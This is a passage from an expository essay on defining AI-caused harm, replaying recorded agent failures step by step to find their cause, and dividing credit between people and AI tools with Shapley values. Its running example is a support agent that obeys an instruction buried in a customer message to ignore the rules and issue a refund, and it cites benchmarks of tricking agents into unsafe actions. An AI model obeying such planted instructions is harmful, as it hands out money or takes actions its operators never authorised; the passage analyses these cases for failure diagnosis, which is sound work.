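Beckers and colleagues make two changes to the comparative account. They replace but-for dependence with Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which allows us to hold other facts as they were, and they replace the default action with a default utility *d*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if

1. the outcome is worse for that person than *d*, and
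2. taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

We hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, so the heart attack counts as a harm. Robin was not harmed, because he had no reason to expect golf clubs. Failing to tip a waiter is a harm in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but not in countries where they can't.

The amount of harm, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define separately, is

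max{0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)}

where *u*(*o*) is the utility of the actual outcome and *u*(*o*′) that of the better one. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts.

The two definitions give different answers for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at being cured, because effective treatments exist, and assume the treatments' effects are independent.

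| Share of patients harmed | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

On their view, Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including the half who would have died of the disease, because the treatment killed them first. Treatment 1 fails 20% of patients, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of those, or 16% of all patients.

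Each group can point to an awkward result in the other's approach. If no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which Beckers and colleagues find unacceptable. Richens and colleagues can answer that a doctor with a duty to treat calls for a different default. Their counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' approach is a drowning soldier whose officer doesn't attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the second shoots the soldier dead. If we hold fixed that the first didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The approach therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

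Whether the system left someone worse off also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the other car would have injured him more. If those were the only two options, the manufacturer can argue that hitting the fence was the lesser harm. Bob says he would have avoided both if the car had alerted him. The manufacturer left out the option of an alert because it assumes drivers need ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away.

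### Counting people and weighing losses

Richens and colleagues measure the size of each loss, but other definitions of counterfactual harm only count how many people are worse off. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that comparing options by these counts can produce a circular ranking. In its hypothetical example, a sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

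At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to a treatment that helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than with no treatment.

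Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing expected utilities instead, which always gives a consistent order but makes the two treatments with 80% survival equally good again. Their example doesn't refute the formula from Richens and colleagues, which weighs losses by size. If that formula uses one default for all the options, each option gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular.

Counting the people left worse off can still be useful as a warning. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the share of people for whom the action that is better on average is worse. For Treatment 2 compared with no treatment, that share is 10%.

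### An adviser worse than a doctor

A hypothetical patient follows an AI's advice and ends up with a health score of 0.6. The score would have been 0.2 with no advice and 0.9 with a doctor's advice.

| Definition | Comparison | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Default action: no advice | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues | Default action: a doctor's advice | 0.3 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility 0.9; a doctor is a possible alternative | 0.3 |
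| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility 0.5; a doctor is a possible alternative | 0 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility 0.9; no advice is the only alternative | 0 |

The last row needs the most attention. Although an AI adviser can't act as a doctor, it can tell the patient to see one. If the patient would have gone, that alternative leads to 0.9, and a vendor who leaves it out of the model hides the harm. If no doctor is within reach, the alternative leads to 0.2, and leaving it out doesn't change the result.

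The patient's own plans also matter. Someone who would otherwise have phoned a doctor loses 0.3 by using the adviser, while someone who would have done nothing gains 0.4. Richens and colleagues allow the default to vary with the circumstances, so both descriptions can be right. But then the same advice harms a patient who has a doctor and benefits one who doesn't, and a company could reduce its measured harm by selling mainly to people with poor access to care. A default utility of 0.9 for everyone would at least show that both patients got less than good care provides, although the second condition still requires an alternative that would have led to a better outcome.

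### Who may choose the default

Neither definition includes a rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, just as a practitioner has to choose the control treatment in a trial. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about the default utility, and they consider this an advantage because it shows what a dispute is about. In one of their examples, a hospital's AI is more accurate than its doctors overall but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the AI's result with what a human would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the AI was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count.

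The choice of default can also reverse a decision. In *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery gives a full cure, worth 1, but carries a small risk of death, worth 0. If that risk is 10% and the default is full health, the medication does a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has got used to life on the medication, the medication does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.05. The patient has the best claim to set the default here, because the disagreement is about what the patient can accept.

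A vendor has a much weaker claim to set the default, since it gains from a low one. The same goes for an AI agent that evaluates its own decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an agent expects from a decision, according to its internal model, relative to a baseline decision. An agent with a poor baseline could expect to do no harm and still leave people worse off than they should be. It would be safer for a regulator or a hospital to set the default before anyone knows the outcome, and to publish that default with the result.

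The default also needs a date, because the available alternatives can change. If patients turn to the adviser and local clinics close, a doctor's advice is no longer a realistic alternative. The harm to the invented patient, measured against what is then available, falls from 0.3 to zero, even though the advice has not improved.

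## Re-running a recorded failure with one step changed

An investigator can come close to re-running a software agent's failure with one step changed, because most of what shaped the agent's decisions is data. If the investigator kept the agent's instructions, the messages it received and the results its tools returned, they can restore the run at some step, change one thing and let the agent continue. They can repeat this hundreds of times. The same test is impossible with a patient who followed an AI's advice, because nobody can take the patient back to the morning before and have them phone a doctor instead.

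*Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a buried instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The company needs to know which of these steps to fix. The refund command sent the money, but the agent gave that command only because it had already decided to.

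### What a reader of the transcript can find

The easiest way to find the decisive step is to give a language model the transcript and ask which step it was. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this on failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2%.

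The benchmark defines the decisive step by a counterfactual, which *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states formally. An action is a decisive error if the failure becomes a success when that action is replaced with a feasible correct one, everything before it is kept, and everything after it is re-run. The decisive step is the earliest such action. A model that only reads the transcript has to predict how that re-run would have gone.

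Scores have risen a lot since then, though by how much depends on the benchmark. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, injecting an error and letting the run continue to failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on 184 runs from the original benchmark and 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*.

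| Model | Right step, original benchmark | Right step, Pro benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, reading the whole transcript | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole transcript | 14.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, reading the whole transcript | 15.8% | 71.7% |
| GLM-5.2, tracing how steps depend on each other | 52.7% | 80.3% |

The last row uses Deng and colleagues' own method. The model first maps how later steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the consequences of suspicious steps.

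The gap between the columns probably comes more from the benchmarks than from the models. An error injected into a run that was going well is likely to stand out, while an agent's own mistakes may start small and build on one another. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* Qwen3.8-Max picked the right step in 72.4% of the Pro runs they used, but in only 11% to 12% of the original runs and 32.4% of the runs in TraceElephant, another benchmark.

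Many of the wrong answers on the original benchmark are off by one step. GLM-5.2 named the exact step in 17.9% of Deng and colleagues' runs but came within one step in 46.7%. Stronger models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and 35.7% of long ones, which average 29.

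Some models may also hold more information than they put into their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. With the best prompt, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the right step in 14.3% of short runs, while the best classifier trained on its activations found it in 47.6%. But the classifiers, unlike the prompted model, had learned from labelled examples, so part of the gain may come from learning what annotators tend to mark.

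A reader can also easily mistake something that often accompanies failures for their cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from ActBench, a collection of attempts to trick agents into unsafe actions. Responses from online services carried the malicious text in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the labelled test cases. After adjustment for the kind of attack and the risky behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous.

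### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay* runs the counterfactual instead of guessing it. It writes a run as

τ = [*s*<sub>0</sub>, (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>), …, (*a*<sub>n</sub>, *o*<sub>n</sub>), *y*]

where *a*<sub>k</sub> is the agent's *k*th action, *o*<sub>k</sub> is the result that came back from the tool, and *y* is a score from 0 to 1 for how the run ended, which the user defines. The agent's choice of action, which is partly random, depends on a state *s*<sub>k</sub>, made up of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. An investigator can intervene in five ways:

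| Intervention | What it could mean for the refund |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The same agent makes its decision again |
| Force an action | The agent refuses the refund |
| Replace a tool's result | The look-up shows that the customer already got a refund |
| Edit the history | The customer's message no longer contains the buried instruction |
| Swap the model | A different model takes over at the decision |

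The method's attributions start from redrawing, which means sampling a step again without changing the agent or its situation. This shows how much the outcome depended on chance at that step. For each step, the method keeps the earlier steps as recorded, redraws that step, and lets the agent continue to the end. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval. If 6 of 20 continuations end in a refund, the estimated chance of a refund is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. If 60 of 200 do, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%.

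The main difficulty is that redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the support agent falls for the message in 30% of draws and always carries out what it decides. In the recorded run, it fell for the message.

| Step to redraw (invented figures) | Continuations with a refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| Decide on a refund | 30% | −70 points |
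| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The look-up had nothing to do with the mistake, yet redrawing it appears to help as much as redrawing the decision, because the agent then has to decide again. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show which step caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* instead picks the last step at which redrawing still rescues the run, meaning the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. It calls this step the point of commitment, and in this run it is the decision.

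The rule's answer can depend on how many continuations the investigator runs. Suppose the agent changes course at the refund command 2% of the time. Twenty continuations will probably contain no such case, so the rule picks the decision. A thousand will contain about twenty, enough for the interval to exclude zero, so the rule picks the command. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this, provided the investigator chose the minimum beforehand.

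The last chance to rescue a run may also come after the step where it first went wrong. If an agent misreads a price at step 3 and skips its usual check at step 9, correcting either step would save the run. The Who&When definition selects step 3 because it is the earliest decisive error, while the point-of-commitment rule selects step 9 because it is the last chance to rescue the run. A developer might reasonably fix both steps.

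### When it takes two errors

*Causal Agent Replay* also includes an artificial run of three steps that fails only if the first two both go wrong. Each goes wrong in 30% of redraws, so both go wrong 9% of the time. The two recorded errors together therefore raise the probability of failure by 91 percentage points, from 9% to 100%.

Scoring the steps one at a time counts some of the blame twice. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the probability of failure falls to 9%, an effect of 91 points. Redrawing only the second leaves the first error in place, and the probability falls to 30%, an effect of 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 91.

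Measuring each error while the other step varies freely leads to the opposite mistake. One error raises the probability of failure only from 9% to 30%, because the other step usually goes right. The two errors then account for 21 points each, or 42 in total, which is less than half of the effect.

The method therefore also estimates Shapley values, which average what each error adds over all possible orders of introducing the errors. An error adds 21 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so each should get 45.5. The estimates were 44 and 45 points, with almost nothing for the third step, and the total was 90.9 points against an exact value of 91.

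This shows that the method can recover an answer its designer planted in a short artificial run, but not how well it works on real failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that it has no validation beyond two such artificial models.

### Correcting or deleting the step instead

Some agents would follow the buried instruction every time. Redrawing the decision would then never prevent the refund, so no step would stand out as the cause, even though the decision was wrong. To find an error that the agent makes consistently, an investigator has to replace the decision with a better one.

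*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) automates this. For each step of a failed run except the last, a language model proposes three small corrections, using the earlier steps and a description of the failure. The system tries each correction and works out what would follow. The step scores 1 if any of the three turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, the system keeps the one that changes the least text.

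Bonagiri and colleagues tested this on more than 3,000 problems in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing. The system repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. It did best on arithmetic, where it repaired 52.4%, and worst on web search, where it repaired 21.9%. In the failed web searches, the agent had often never found the information it needed.

These figures are a generous measure of how well the system finds causes. The system could not execute the corrected runs on the two browsing benchmarks, so a model predicted whether they would succeed. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of those repairs by hand and confirmed 90.9% for web search and 86.2% for medical browsing. The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Taking the answer away lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on web search and 6 on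 medical browsing. A model that knows the answer can put it into a late step and make a run succeed, even if the run went wrong much earlier.

A successful repair is also weaker evidence if the later steps are partly random, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. An investigator can check this by resampling the step without correcting it and comparing the success rate with that of the repaired runs. REFLECT, another method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, sends the agent a repair message and then uses a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step as controls.

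On the programming problems, letting the model revise its whole solution repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for single-step corrections. But revising the whole solution can change many things at once, so a successful repair doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

Deleting a step answers another question. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* defines the contribution of a step *e* as

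*U*(τ) − *U*(τ[*e* → ∅])

which is the value of the actual run minus its value with the step replaced by nothing. The support agent's look-up was correct, so there is nothing in it to correct. But without it the agent might have had no order to refund, and deleting it would then show that the refund depended on it. The same is true of many innocent steps in a failed run. Deletion is more useful for finding out which steps a successful run could have done without.

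In the refund case, having the agent make the decision again shows whether it was unlucky, while replacing the decision with a correct one shows whether a better decision would have prevented the loss. If deciding again usually prevents the loss, it might be enough to have the agent decide several times and compare its answers. If only a corrected decision prevents it, the company has to change the agent.

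### Whether the restored run is the same run

All these comparisons assume that the restored run starts from the same state the recorded run had reached. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved snapshots of 24 states partway through a run and computed a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the saved data change. They replaced the model with a fixed script containing the right answers, so any difference between two continuations had to come from the environment or from how they restored it.

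They restored each snapshot five times. The five copies had identical hashes, and their continuations agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they often differed from the live run:

| How the run was restored | States that diverged, 5% tool failures | States that diverged, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| From the snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| From the snapshot, with the position of the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
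| By repeating the recorded steps from the start | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Programs usually take their random numbers from a long sequence determined by a starting value, called the seed. The snapshot did not record how much of the sequence the live run had already used. Every copy therefore started from the same wrong place in the sequence, and the tools failed at the same moments in all the copies but at different moments in the live run. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the restoration had worked.

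The script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so the final grade never changed, and checking only the outcome would also have missed the problem. An agent that responds to a failed call by trying something else could get a different result, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this with a model in the loop.

They propose a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. The investigator should restore a saved state, change only the suspected cause and run the agent from there. A method that uses fewer resources, such as reading transcripts, is acceptable if someone has validated it against cases that such experiments have settled.

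The investigator should also publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which the restored run agrees with the original when the history is left unedited. To say what would have happened in one particular run, the investigator needs a restored copy that repeats the original exactly, including its random numbers. If the claim is only about how often such runs fail, the two need to behave alike on average over repeated continuations, within a margin the investigator set in advance. In both cases, the investigator should also test whether the comparison would detect a real difference.

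*Causal Agent Replay* makes claims about frequencies, so it doesn't need to restore the position of the random stream. It still needs evidence that its restored states behave like the originals. It proposes reporting how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded actions, but gives no figure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that neither CausalFlow nor *Who&When Pro* reports a measured certificate either, and that they themselves have not yet done a study that meets the whole standard.

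Editing the history can also create a situation that could never have arisen. If the agent has already sent the refund, removing that decision from its history makes the history contradict the bank account. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring the total effect of an error that changed the world by either restoring the run to a point before the error or changing the history and the world together.

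### Models, tools and people that do not repeat

A model on a vendor's servers may give different answers to identical requests, even at settings meant to remove randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* explains that computer arithmetic rounds differently depending on the order of operations, which can change with the number of requests a server handles together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four calls they could compare gave the same output, while all 34 did on a system they controlled. Four calls are very few, and the service may have ignored the seed, but an investigator can't assume exact replay. Continuing the run repeatedly can still show how often such a run fails, but if the vendor has since replaced the model, the results describe a different agent.

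Tools with real effects are a bigger obstacle. Running the support agent two hundred times against a real payment system could send two hundred refunds, so the demonstrations in *Causal Agent Replay* use mock tools with reproducible results. Results from mock tools may not carry over if the real payment system would have delayed or refused some of the refunds. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* adds that a text log isn't enough to reconstruct hidden state, undo irreversible operations or restore an outside service to its state during the original run.

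Even a purely simulated environment can be hard to restore. In a second one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried, copying the saved database files back had no effect at first because the program kept using a version in memory. The program gave no error message, and they noticed the problem only because they had checked whether the restored data matched the saved data.

People are the hardest part of a run to restore. If a corrected agent asks the customer for proof of purchase, the record contains no reply, because the real agent never asked. The investigator can't get that reply now, since the customer has received the money and knows how the exchange ended. A language model could play the customer, but the result would depend on how well it imitated a person in a situation that nobody observed. The replay is reliable only until the agent first does something that would have changed what the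 customer did.

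## Dividing an outcome with the Shapley value

Knowing what each contributor changed doesn't tell us how to divide the outcome among them. In the invented hospital, the radiologist and the AI tool together find 90 of the 100 tumours, and the radiologist alone would find 80. Suppose the tool alone would find 70 if the hospital treated its marks as final, and nobody would find any if both were absent.

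A contributor's leave-one-out effect is the outcome with everyone present minus the outcome with that contributor removed. The radiologist's is 90 − 70 = 20 tumours and the tool's is 90 − 80 = 10. A hospital that divided credit this way would assign credit for 30 tumours and leave 60 unassigned. If the pair finds every tumour that either would find alone, those 60 are the ones that each would find alone. Removing just one of the two loses none of these tumours, so neither gets credit for them.

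When contributors need each other, their leave-one-out effects add up to more than the outcome itself. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes two farmers moving a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one person. If either farmer leaves, the lump stays where it is, so each gets credit for moving one lump and together they get credit for two.

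Scaling the effects until they add up to the whole outcome doesn't always work. When two alarms sound and either alone would have brought the nurse, each alarm's effect is zero, so the effects still add up to zero after scaling.

### Letting the contributors join one at a time

Game theorists describe this kind of problem as a cooperative game. It has a set *N* of *n* players and a function *v* that gives the value of every coalition, which is the outcome when only that group of players takes part. The players can be people, machines, or even the successive actions of one agent, though actions raise extra problems. With *R* for the radiologist and *A* for the AI tool, the hospital's game is:

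*v*(nobody) = 0, *v*(*R*) = 80, *v*(*A*) = 70, *v*(*R*, *A*) = 90

To divide an outcome among players, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley imagined them joining one at a time and credited each with what it added on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | Radiologist adds | AI tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, then AI tool | 80 | 10 |
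| AI tool, then radiologist | 20 | 70 |
| Average | 50 | 40 |

The general formula for player *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> (|*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!) · (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

The sum covers every coalition *S* that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty one, and |*S*| is the number of players in *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. With two players, this proportion is always one half.

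Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms that only this rule satisfies together:

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value with nobody.
2. Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
3. Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
4. Linearity: if we add two outcomes together, each player's shares add up too. The shares for lung tumours and breast tumours, for example, sum to the shares for both kinds.

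The leave-one-out effects lacked efficiency. In the hospital example, the Shapley value gives each player the tumours that only that player would find, plus half of the 60 that both would find. The radiologist gets 20 + 30 = 50 and the tool gets 10 + 30 = 40.

Equal division of overlapping work matters in training too. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) is about language models that learn from several attempts at the same problem. If two attempts follow the same line of reasoning, removing either one alone loses nothing, so leave-one-out credit rewards neither. The Shapley value divides the credit equally between them.

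A strong contributor's Shapley value can be much lower than the score it would achieve alone. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports results for pairs of language models, averaged over 32 tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone, but its Shapley value was 0.668 when it worked with a weaker model. A two-player Shapley value is the average of what a player adds when it joins first and when it joins second, so GPT-5 must have added only about 0.40 when it joined second. The weaker model may already have been able to do part of the work, or the two may have interfered with each other, but the Shapley value doesn't distinguish between these cases.

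The shares also don't depend on how the outcome came about. The AI controller and the nurse each get half the credit for stopping the infusion pump, although the nurse's press had no effect. Two alarms that sound together also get half each. Halpern's definition of an actual cause can distinguish these cases because it uses the sequence of events, whereas a cooperative game contains only the coalition values.

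### Coalitions that nobody has observed

Each coalition value is itself a counterfactual about absence, so every earlier difficulty in specifying the absent version returns. The figure of 80 for the radiologist assumes intact skills and no other software. With the alternatives from the first section, the shares change:

| The world without the AI tool | *v*(*R*) | Radiologist's share | AI tool's share |
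|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, skills intact | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Radiologist with older software | 86 | 53 | 37 |
| Radiologist alone, after coming to rely on the tool | 74 | 47 | 43 |

In the second row, the radiologist also gets credit for the older software's help. In the third row, the tool's share grows because it has made the radiologist worse at working without it.

The value of 70 for the tool alone is harder to interpret. A researcher could run the tool on old scans and count the tumours it marks. But if the outcome is the number of patients treated, no patients are treated with the tool alone, because nobody acts on its marks. Then *v*(*A*) is 0, the radiologist adds 90 when joining second, and the shares become 85 for the radiologist and 5 for the tool, even though both do the same work as before.

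Some coalitions are impossible. Much of the research on Shapley values is about explaining a model's predictions, with the facts about a person as the players and the prediction as the outcome. To leave a fact out, researchers commonly replace it with the corresponding fact from someone else's record. Frye and colleagues note that, with census data, this can create a person who has never married and is also a husband. The model still produces a prediction for that person, which is included in the average.

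Imagining a person free of the AI's influence may be just as unrealistic. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that an AI's suggestions and questions can affect people's goals and intermediate judgements, which makes the human and AI contributions hard to tell apart by looking only at the finished work.

One response is to use only the run that actually happened. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes such a method and shows that it reduces to the Shapley value when agents solve separate parts of a problem and their contributions don't interact. But that case is easy, because the leave-one-out effects already add up to the total.

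### Splitting the AI in two

The shares also depend on what counts as one player. Suppose the AI tool consists of a model that analyses the scan (*A*<sub>1</sub>) and a program that turns the analysis into marks (*A*<sub>2</sub>). Neither works without the other. If we treat them as separate players, the radiologist still finds 80 alone or with only one of them. The two AI parts together find 70, and all three players find 90.

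| Order of joining | *R* adds | *A*<sub>1</sub> adds | *A*<sub>2</sub> adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*, *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub> | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| *R*, *A*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| *A*<sub>1</sub>, *R*, *A*<sub>2</sub> | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| *A*<sub>2</sub>, *R*, *A*<sub>1</sub> | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>, *R* | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| *A*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub>, *R* | 20 | 70 | 0 |
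| Average | 60 | 15 | 15 |

The radiologist's share rises from 50 to 60 and the AI's total falls from 40 to 30, although nothing in the hospital has changed. The AI starts working only when its second part joins, and by then the radiologist has already joined in four of the six orders, rather than in half. The radiologist therefore gets credit for the overlapping tumours more often.

If the AI is divided into *k* parts that all need one another, the radiologist's share is 80 − 60/(*k* + 1). If the vendor's engineers listed nine such parts, the radiologist would get 74 and the AI's parts would get 16 in total.

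Splitting can also help the AI. Suppose the tool contains two identical models, each able to do the whole job, and they count as separate players. The radiologist then joins before both models in only a third of the orders, so the radiologist's share falls to 40 and the AI's rises to 50. A vendor whose payment depended on these shares would have a reason to install a spare model and list it separately.

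### What the alternatives give up

The Banzhaf value also averages what a player adds to each coalition of the other players, but it weights every coalition equally. When the AI is one player, this gives the same shares as the Shapley value, 50 and 40. When the AI has two parts, the radiologist adds 80 to three of the four possible coalitions and 20 to the fourth, an average of 65. Each AI part adds 70 to one coalition, 10 to another and nothing to the other two, an average of 20.

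The AI's total stays at 40, as it should. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, call this property 2-efficiency, meaning that merging two players doesn't change their combined value. But the values no longer add up to the outcome, since 65 + 40 is 105 and the hospital found only 90 tumours. The total is also guaranteed to stay the same only when the AI is split into two parts. With three parts that all need one another, each gets 10, and the AI's total falls to 30.

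Scaling the values down to a total of 90 brings the original problem back, because the AI would then get 40 as one player but about 34 as two. In voting games, where players hold votes and a coalition wins if it has enough of them, people usually scale the Banzhaf values to add up to 1. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) shows that a voter who splits its votes between two names can at most double its total scaled value. But if there are enough other voters, a voter who decides every vote alone can lose most of its scaled value by splitting.

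Frye and colleagues keep the additions from the Shapley table but don't weight all orders equally. Their asymmetric Shapley values let known causes join before their effects. The AI tool marks the scans before the radiologist reads them, so only the order with the tool first would count, and the tool would get 70 and the radiologist 20. They also allow the reverse weighting, which favours immediate causes and would give the radiologist 80 and the tool 10. Neither weighting preserves symmetry, so two equally useful contributors can get different shares.

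Taking causal order into account can reveal influence that ordinary Shapley values miss. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value when they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other facts. This is because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

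Weighting the orders could also correct the shares when the AI is split. If we count only the four orders in which its parts join consecutively, the shares return to 50 and 40. But someone has to decide which parts belong together, which is the same question that splitting raised.

| Method | Radiologist, AI as one player | Radiologist, AI as two parts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20, 10 | 20, 20 | A correct total |
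| Shapley | 50, 40 | 60, 30 | Consistency when players split |
| Banzhaf | 50, 40 | 65, 40 | A correct total |
| Asymmetric Shapley, AI first | 20, 70 | 20, 70 | Equal treatment of equal players |

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the coalition values instead of the weights. For a model that uses facts *X* to make a prediction *f*(*X*), they define

*v*(*S*) = E(*f*(*X*) | do(*X*<sub>S</sub> = *x*<sub>S</sub>))

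where "do" means that an intervention sets the facts in *S* to their actual values and lets the others respond. This keeps all four axioms. The tumour game already works in a similar way, because its values also describe interventions.

Heskes and colleagues tried this on a model of bicycle hire in Washington. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Shapley values that ignore causal links between the facts attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal version credited both season and temperature, so it explained the two predictions differently.

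In an invented version of the example, the day's temperature adds 1,000 rentals to the prediction, and we would expect 600 of them from the season alone. The model doesn't use the season directly, so Shapley values that ignore causal links give the season nothing. Asymmetric Shapley values that put the season first give it 600. Causal Shapley values average over both orders and give it 300.

The causal version is also more stable than the asymmetric one. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing only one input doesn't help predict the output, so the input added second gets all the credit. When the output is 1, each input has an ordinary Shapley value of ¼. If someone adds a causal link of strength zero from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½, even though the link has no effect.

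According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for both methods, the user must supply at least a partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also state which groups of facts have a hidden common cause. Causal Shapley values still treat all orders equally, so splitting a player can still change the shares.

### Too many coalitions to test

Two players can form four coalitions, counting the empty one. Ten players can form 1,024, and 20 can form more than a million. Calculating the Shapley value exactly therefore soon becomes impractical unless the game has a simple structure.

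The usual remedy is to sample random orders. For each one, an investigator lets the players join in that order and records what each adds, then averages the results. In the game with the split AI, the radiologist adds either 80 or 20 tumours, and an average over 100 orders would typically be off by about 2.8. Halving that error would take 400 orders, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

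Witter and colleagues reduce the error by using the linearity axiom. They measure a sample of coalitions and fit the results with a simpler function whose Shapley values a computer can calculate exactly. They then estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the actual outcomes and the simpler function's predictions, and add these to the exact values. Across eight datasets, the error could be 11 times lower than with the most popular sampling method.

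These savings matter most when a computer can test each coalition by running a model again. A hospital with ten contributors would have to withhold different combinations of staff and tools from patients. It would need many patients for each combination to get a reliable value, and sampling methods can't fill in the values they need if the hospital can't measure them.

Some methods named after Shapley don't compute his average. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of agents with what it calls Shapley-based credit. It describes estimating every agent's credit as computationally intractable, so it instead takes the score of a run minus the score with one worker agent masked out. This is a leave-one-out effect, so two workers that could each replace the other might both get no credit.

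### Credit for the past and decisions about the future

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have disagreed about which number should guide their donations. They often measure the leave-one-out effect of a donor or charity, which they call its "counterfactual impact". Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that Shapley values would lead to better choices.

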